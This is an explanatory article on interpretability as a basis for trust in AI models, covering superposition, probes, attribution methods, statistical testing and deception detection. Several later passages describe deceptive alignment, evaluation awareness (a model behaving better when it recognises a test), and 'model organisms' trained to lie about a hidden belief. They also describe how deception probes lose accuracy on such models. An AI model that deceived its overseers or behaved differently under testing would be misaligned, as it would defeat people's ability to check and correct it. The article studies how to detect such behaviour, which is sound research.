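# Interpreting AI systems to build trust: empirical and conceptual approaches compared

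## What is inside a model and two ways to study it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the insides of trained models to find out what they compute and why they behave as they do. These models are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Developers choose the shape of the network, the training data and a training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can build a capable system this way without understanding the mechanisms it has learned, and that they almost never do understand them.

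Researchers look inside models partly out of scientific curiosity and in large part to build trust. People who rely on a model for something important want better grounds for trusting it than its good behaviour so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behaviour is weak evidence because two models can give the same outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers disagree about how to tell such cases apart. Some start with experiments on real models, while others start by defining what would count as an explanation or a guarantee.

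### From text to activations

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. It then computes new numbers from these, and more from the results. The numbers it computes while processing an input are called activations. They change from one input to the next, while the network's weights stay the same.

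The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It multiplies the activations at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In the sentence "Anna forgot her coat", attention can carry information about "Anna" to the position of "her". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.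 The entries of the longer list are what people usually call a transformer's neurons.

Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the vector that is already there. If h₀ is the starting vector for a token, a₁ and m₁ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer 1 add, and a₂ and m₂ are what layer 2 adds, then after two layers the vector is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

and so on up the stack. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which researchers usually absorb into the neighbouring weights.) This running sum is the residual stream. The Bau Lab, a university research group, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea. After the last layer, the network compares the sum with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector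 is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed to it, which makes transformers more open to analysis than they might have been.

### Why reading every number is not enough

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it, record every activation, change one and run it again. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a living brain. But this access does not amount to understanding, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) relays a comparison that helps show why. Interpreting a network is like reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where every instruction can be read but the names and comments that explained their purpose are gone. A network is harder to interpret because no readable version ever existed.

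The raw numbers are also misleading for a mathematical reason, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes for word vectors. If we apply an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to all the vectors and build its inverse into the weights applied to them, the network behaves exactly as before, but the entries of its vectors are completely different. The same is approximately true of the residual stream, so there is no reason for its seventeenth entry, for example, to mean anything by itself. Neurons inside an MLP are different because ReLU acts on each one separately. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

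Even when researchers work out a mechanism, it can be foreign to them. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. The researchers who studied it recognised the method only in retrospect.

### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

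If single numbers are the wrong unit for describing a model, the usual alternative is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, any property that people understand, would exclude some properties that models use, since a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They leaned towards the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular and advised against settling on any definition early.

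Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. How far the activation vector extends along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the well-known GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

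The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, looks false. Researchers have found that some language models, including GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, which a single direction cannot do. Many experiments support the weak version, that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because no single failure counts against it and each new model is a new object of study. They propose fixing the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset before making the claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered the same. For practical purposes, the hypothesis is a useful approximation that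 holds in some places, which is also how Barez and colleagues treat it.

### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be the exception in large language models. They propose that this is due to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

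*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can work in a small case, with three colours stored in two dimensions. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows spread evenly around a circle. A colour mixture is stored as the sum of the arrows for the colours present. Reading a colour back means multiplying the stored vector by that colour's arrow, entry by entry, adding the results, and applying ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero.

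| Colours present, each at strength 1 | Stored vector | Read-out for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is present, the read-out is exact, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds at any strength. When two are present, the read-out gives the right colours at half strength. When all three are present at full strength, the arrows cancel, and no method could distinguish the mixture from no colour at all. Partial mixtures can also be indistinguishable, since red at one third gives the same vector as full red with green and blue at two thirds each. But if no more than two colours are ever present together, every stored vector has a single correct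 reading, and a better decoder than the one in the table could also recover the strengths. Superposition depends on this sparsity, and can work when most features are absent most of the time. The example also produces polysemantic neurons, since the first entry of the stored vector changes with red, green and blue.

A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives an exponential storage capacity even when a simple linear operation must be able to read each feature back.

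Elhage and colleagues also showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

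Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but other causes can too. For example, if two neurons represent two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' own axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. Researchers have also found polysemantic neurons in networks with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that standard measures overstate superposition because they count neurons that respond only to a shared word form, such as "bank" in its two senses.

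### Empirical and conceptual approaches

An empirical approach starts from a real model and something measurable about it. The researcher tries a method, checks the result against inputs or behaviour not used to build the method, and keeps what works. Sharkey and colleagues generalise this standard by defining understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

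A conceptual approach starts by defining what is to be explained or guaranteed. The researcher works out what follows from the definition and only then builds a method to fit. The approach succeeds if the definition captures what people care about and the method can be proved, or at least shown, to satisfy it under stated assumptions. The colour example comes from work of this kind. Ivanitskiy and colleagues first defined successful storage to mean that the read-out identifies exactly which features are present, and they considered only features that are either on or off. These choices let them prove that, for certain evenly spread sets of directions, the read-out is correct for every combination of active features, provided the number active is at most on the order of the square root of the number of neurons. The proof does not show whether the features of a real language model are on or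 off, or whether their directions are evenly spread.

(Concept-based interpretability, despite its name, is mostly empirical in this sense: the researcher picks a human concept and searches a model's activations for it.)

The two approaches can be compared by how each would begin to study whether a model knows that it is being tested. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Barez and colleagues note that this is often hard to detect from outputs alone.

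An empirical researcher would collect two sets of prompts, one from safety tests and one from ordinary use, run the model on both and record its activations. She would train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to distinguish the two sets, then test it on prompts from sources not used in training. If it did well, she might subtract the direction it had learned from the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour on the safety tests changed. She would count it a success if the probe scored high on the new prompts or if the behaviour changed as she had predicted.

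A conceptual researcher would first ask what it means for a model to "know" that it is being tested. It could mean that the information is present in the model's activations, that later layers use it, or that the model would act differently if that information alone changed. Test prompts often differ from real ones in length or layout, so a probe could separate the two even if nothing in the model treated a test as a test. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from statistical presence to an account that correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to, and "know" could refer to several of them. The researcher would also ask what evidence would show that the model does not know. A failed probe is not enough, because the information might be there in a form the probe cannot read. The risk of the conceptual approach is that it produces a definition nobody can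 check on a model of realistic size.

Most research combines the empirical and conceptual approaches, and often has to. Lee and colleagues retell the history of OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that looked for black and white pieces in its activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which might have been taken as evidence that the network did not represent the board linearly. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" against "your piece", so the experiment gave a clear answer only after they had changed the concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* also combines the two approaches, starting with definitions and then turning to trained networks.

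The methods themselves fall into families, and each answers a different question.

| Method family | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Scores each part of the input by its influence on the output | Which parts of the input mattered for this output? |
| Probes | Trains a small classifier on activations | Can this property be read from the model's activations? |
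| Causal interventions | Changes an internal quantity and measures the effect; steering, which adds or subtracts a direction, is one kind | Does the output depend on this quantity? |
| Feature and circuit descriptions | Breaks activations into features, often with sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a few active features), and traces the connections that produce a behaviour | What parts does the computation have, and how do they work together? |
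| Explanations in words | Reads the model's written reasoning, or translates its activations into sentences | What is the model computing, in ordinary language? |
| Proofs and estimates | Derives a bound or a probability from the model's weights and structure | How badly, or how often, can the model fail on a stated range of inputs? |

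## When trust in a model is warranted

Researchers often present interpretability methods as ways to build trust, but a method can make people trust a model more without giving them better reasons to. Judging whether the added trust is warranted requires an account of what trust is and what would justify it. Engineering psychologists worked on these questions long before language models existed, because pilots, ships' crews and factory operators also have to decide how far to rely on machines they do not fully understand.

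### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone who is uncertain and vulnerable achieve their goals. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. The two usually go together, but an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort.

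People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They also want trust to be specific, so that confidence in one function of a system does not extend to the others. For example, someone may have good reason to trust a language model to correct grammar but not to calculate a drug dose.

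*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people always trust an AI model to keep some contract, such as not discriminating by race, and that any discussion of trust should state the contract. It calls a model trustworthy with respect to a contract if the model is capable of keeping it. Because trust is an attitude of the user and trustworthiness is a property of the model, either can exist without the other.

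On their account, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. We can check this, at least in principle, by making the model worse and seeing whether the person's trust falls. Suppose someone trusts a model because it has a polished interface. If we damaged the model and left the interface alone, their trust would stay the same, so it was unwarranted even if the original model was good. For practical purposes, warranted trust is reliance based on good evidence that the system will do what people rely on it to do. The causal test helps explain what makes evidence good, which is that it would probably have looked different if the model could not keep the contract.

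A user's confidence in a model is not evidence that trust in it is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate. An assessor, such as a regulator or a developer's safety team, can examine whether a model meets a contract without relying on the model, and users can then rely on the assessor's findings. Their trust is warranted if the assessor's evidence is good and they have reason to trust the assessor. The second condition concerns people and institutions. An assessor learns nothing about a model from a survey showing that users trust it more after reading an explanation.

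Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from a model's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its behaviour in tests or in use. Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning for the task. A layperson could read every branch of a small decision tree that makes a specialist's diagnosis and still have no basis for intrinsic trust, because she does not know what good reasoning about the disease looks like.

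*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives reasons to want more than extrinsic trust. If trust were only confidence that a model will perform well, showing that it is accurate should be enough, and interpretability would have no purpose. But people may instead use "trust" to mean feeling at ease with a model, expecting it to serve their real objective when that differs from the training objective, or being willing to hand over control. That willingness depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it fails on cases that people find easy, that is a reason to keep a person in charge even when its average score is high. Lipton concludes that people ask for interpretability when test scores do not capture what they want from a model in use.

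### The argument that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. The argument has five steps:

1. A trained model is a function. The same input, including any random seed, always gives the same output, so a model is a tool and has no motives to assess.
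2. To trust a model is to expect it to keep a contract. A contract consists of tasks that score the model's behaviour, a distribution of data, and a rule that turns the scores into success or failure.
3. Anyone who can run the model at will can score it on any task and any data.
4. Running the model at will is therefore enough to evaluate trust, and seeing inside it is unnecessary.
5. Seeing inside a complex model cannot replace running it. Programmers test code that they have already read, and medicine requires trials of drugs even when there are good theoretical reasons to expect them to work. Interpretability alone is therefore insufficient.

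In symbols, the assessor wants to know

P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

which is the probability, given the evidence B, that the model f succeeds on the contract's tasks T over its data distribution D. Shen calls the items in B behaviour certificates. They can include findings about a model's internals, but only so far as these support a conclusion about its behaviour.

Everyday experience suggests that trust does not always require explanation. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but gradually come to trust the device. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives another objection to the view that trust requires explanation. If the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, and nobody can assess a model's trustworthiness without an explanation, then improving a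 model's accuracy would make its trustworthiness harder to assess. That seems backwards, because accuracy should count towards trustworthiness.

Step 5 is plausible but proves less than it seems to. Shen acknowledges that anyone who can read a model's internals can almost always run it too, so hardly anyone has to choose between reading and running. Shen also appeals to theorems showing that some questions about some programs cannot be answered without running them. Those theorems cover programs that may never stop, whereas a transformer computes each token in a fixed number of steps. Networks are hard to understand by inspection because they are large.

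The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is true only in principle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so testers can try only a sample. To choose the sample well, they need to know what inputs the model will receive in use. Shen recognises this problem and distinguishes between estimating a model's performance from data from the contract and inferring it from other evidence when those data are unavailable. Knowledge of the model's internals could help with inference. The argument therefore shows that interpretability is unnecessary when assessors have plenty of representative data, but it doesn't settle the other cases.

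Shen also grants that interpretability is good at finding faults. Researchers analysing one image classifier found that it used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. We can predict from this, without collecting new images, that it will tend to mislabel sauce without spoons and spoons without sauce. Trustworthiness is harder to establish this way, because even dozens of findings that a model has learned sensible things do not show that it will keep a contract.

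### When tests and use differ

Critics of purely behavioural evidence point to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is tested on and those it receives in use. Lipton retells the case of a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It gave lower risk scores to patients who also had asthma. The data supported this because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they would have given asthmatic patients less of the treatment that had been protecting them, and the predictions would have become wrong. Testing on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who saw the rule about asthma could have spotted it.

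Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, measured the effect of a shift in data. They trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One learned from the original online discussion group messages. The other learned from the same messages after the researchers removed many features that would not carry over to other text. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the original training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They tested both classifiers on web pages about the two subjects.

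| Classifier | Accuracy on unseen messages from the same groups | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the standard test would have picked the worse classifier. A defender of Shen's view could point out that it took another behavioural test, on the web pages, to establish which classifier was worse. But someone has to suspect a problem before they look for the right data, and an explanation that highlights "Posting" would give them a reason to suspect one.

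The problem is harder if the model might behave differently in tests than in real use. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing but has other aims that would later show in its actions. A model that can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, might pass any number of tests and still fail in use.

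In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, defend judging AI systems by their behaviour. They argue that people cannot inspect each other's brains, and that the reasons people give for their actions are often stories they made up afterwards. People get along by questioning one another, checking for consistency and seeing who responds to criticism. Chater and Myers want people to do the same with AI systems throughout their use. They suggest that practical trust may depend most on whether a system is coherent across contexts and corrects itself when challenged.

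People who would trust a model because its behavior is coherent accept that a coherent system may still be deceiving us, and that internal analysis matters a great deal for safety. They also note that we trust other people partly because we share the same kind of mind, which considerably limits the argument for trusting models on similar evidence. A few conversations with a new colleague are informative because we already know a lot about people in general. We know much less about how a language model's good answers in one setting carry over to another, so we have to rely more on the number and variety of our observations.

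### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets, and that testers draw n of these inputs independently and see no failures. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, we find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

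p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows what each bound would allow for a model that people use 10 million times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

A large developer could run three million tests, but judging the results is harder. At one minute each, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single failure would also raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then changed the model to fix the fault, they would need to start counting again for the new model.

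The calculation also rests on assumptions that may be false. Jacovi and colleagues list three for any evaluation: the data are accurate and representative, the world does not shift much over time, and the metric measures the contract. The rule of three needs versions of all of these, as well as independent tests. If testers write 3,000 scenarios and reword each one 1,000 times, and all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, they have the equivalent of only 3,000 tests, so their bound is one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

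Distribution shift can do as much damage. If a fraction s of real inputs belong to a kind that the tests left out, the model could fail on every one of them, and all we can say is that

p ≤ (1 − s) × 3/n + s

With s = 0.001, the failure rate could be one in a thousand no matter how large n is. Attackers make things worse because they search for inputs that cause failures rather than drawing them at random.

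The people or programs that grade the tests also have to recognise failures. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If they cannot recognise one kind of failure at all, such as a well-hidden flaw in computer code, a run with no detected failures puts no bound on how often that kind occurs. And if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results describe only its behaviour in tests it recognises.

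A few thousand representative tests may be enough for a contract whose failures are merely annoying. When even one failure in a million would be too many, assessors need other evidence. Some researchers try to estimate how often rare failures occur from a model's structure, without sampling them. Interpretability could also support the assumptions behind ordinary tests. For example, if assessors knew that a model handles tested and untested inputs by the same mechanism, they would have some reason to extend the test results to the untested inputs.

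### Two ways of scoring the input

Input attribution is a useful case for asking whether explanations supply such evidence, because researchers have studied both how well it reflects the model and how it affects people. LIME, a widely known method introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one prediction at a time and needs only the ability to run the model.

To explain why a classifier f labelled a message x as atheist, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words removed, runs f on each copy, and fits a simple model g to the results. It chooses the explanation by solving

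ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here G is the set of simple models allowed, usually linear ones. Each altered copy is z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain in it. The loss L adds up the squared differences between the classifier's output and the simple model's prediction. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes copies close to the original count for more, where D is a distance measure and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, here by ruling out explanations that use more than a fixed number of words. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

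Suppose that only "Posting" and "Jesus" affect the classifier's prediction for an invented message. The probability of atheism is 0.7 for the full message, 0.9 without "Jesus", 0.3 without "Posting", and 0.5 without either. A linear model fits these numbers exactly if it starts at 0.5, adds 0.4 when "Posting" is present and subtracts 0.2 when "Jesus" is present. The user sees the weights +0.4 and −0.2, and can tell that the classifier relies on "Posting", an irrelevant word.

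The fit is rarely this good. If f is strongly nonlinear near x, no linear model will match it well, and changing σ can change the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also acknowledge that the method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro".

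A gradient saliency map uses the network's own derivatives. For an image x and a class c, it scores each pixel value xᵢ by

Mᵢ(x) = |∂f_c(x)/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the output for that class would change if the pixel value changed slightly. Lipton warns that such a map is purely local, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. Ribeiro and colleagues add that gradients are close to zero when a model is confident. If a model turns a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of s. That multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the map can fade even though the score depends on the pixels as strongly as before.

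A map could also look convincing while depending very little on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful explanation should change substantially. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the higher layers were random. The researchers noted that some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

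"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests an explanation by randomizing the model's weights and checking whether the explanation changes. Jacovi and colleagues propose a similar test for trust, which is to damage the model and check whether people's trust in it changes. A person who trusted a classifier because of its Guided Backpropagation map would have seen nearly the same map for a classifier with randomized weights, so her trust would have been unwarranted. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

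### How explanations affect people's judgement

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

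Trust moved in the right direction, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. It also had no good classifier, so it cannot show whether explanations would have raised trust in a model that deserved it. The experiment with the two text classifiers is more informative on this point. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, with 100 participants for each version. The participants saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were generally good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages.

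In both experiments, common sense was enough to recognise the fault. Results are less encouraging when a model is usually right and people have to notice its occasional mistakes. Shen cites evidence that people were less able to correct the mistakes of interpretable models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments of this kind with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. All of them saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Those who saw the formula were worse at noticing large errors, such as the model's price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that these participants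 had too much information to take in.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's answers improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

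Explanations can reduce this over-reliance if they make the AI's answers easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much participants stood to gain from a correct answer.

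In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model's responses included explanations, people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This supports the earlier finding that explanations alone do not help people separate right answers from wrong ones, and suggests that people do better when they have something to check.

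The explanations in that experiment were text from the model, not descriptions of its internals, and the participants were not professional assessors. But expertise may not be much protection. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists who understood some of the mathematics were prone to unwarranted trust in models. An assessor who relies on an interpretability tool can run a check similar to the 2018 sanity checks. A colleague plants a known fault in some copies of a model without telling her which, and she sees whether the tool leads her to trust those copies less.

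## Finding which concepts a model represents and which it uses

Input attribution scores the parts of an input but does not show what the model computes from them. To find that out, researchers study the model's internal activations. They may claim that the activations contain a piece of information, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, or that the model uses this information to produce its output. People often confuse these two claims. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, when a model summarises a letter, its activations might contain information about the writer's age even if the summary does not depend on it.

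Probes give evidence about what the activations contain. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels, runs the model on them and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token. The probe turns that vector into a probability:

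p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss as small as possible, where y is 1 for examples that have the property and 0 for the rest:

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights. Some probes take the features of a sparse autoencoder as input instead of the raw activations, and others replace the single weighted sum with a small neural network.

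Probes take little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate checker.

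A probe produces a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of real cases above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases above it. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it covers all thresholds, but it can hide poor recall at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice.

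### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it is good at learning, whatever the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word goes with which label. They then define

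selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes both reach 97% on parts of speech, but one reaches 71% on the control task and the other 93%, their selectivities are 26 and 4 percentage points. We learn much less about the model from the second probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. The choice of probe also affected conclusions about the model. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were substantially more selective.

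Control tasks can reveal that a probe has memorised, but not that it has learned something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe could learn to detect the instruction and still have high selectivity. Such correlations have been the main difficulty with probes for deception.

### Probes for deception

A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words, so a detector that reads a model's activations might tell them apart when one that reads only text cannot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying what appeared to be a mistake in the released code, which set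 the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.96 on clean benchmarks but fell when the style of the text changed. Training linear probes on a wider range of styles brought the average back to about 0.98 on styles not used in training, which suggests that the fragility came largely from narrow training data rather than from the use of linear probes.

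Changing how a model came to lie is a harder test than changing the style. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute first told 31 open models to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly. They then trained 13 "model organisms", models given a known fault for research. One behaved as if the user were female, choosing feminine word endings in French translations, but denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

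| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

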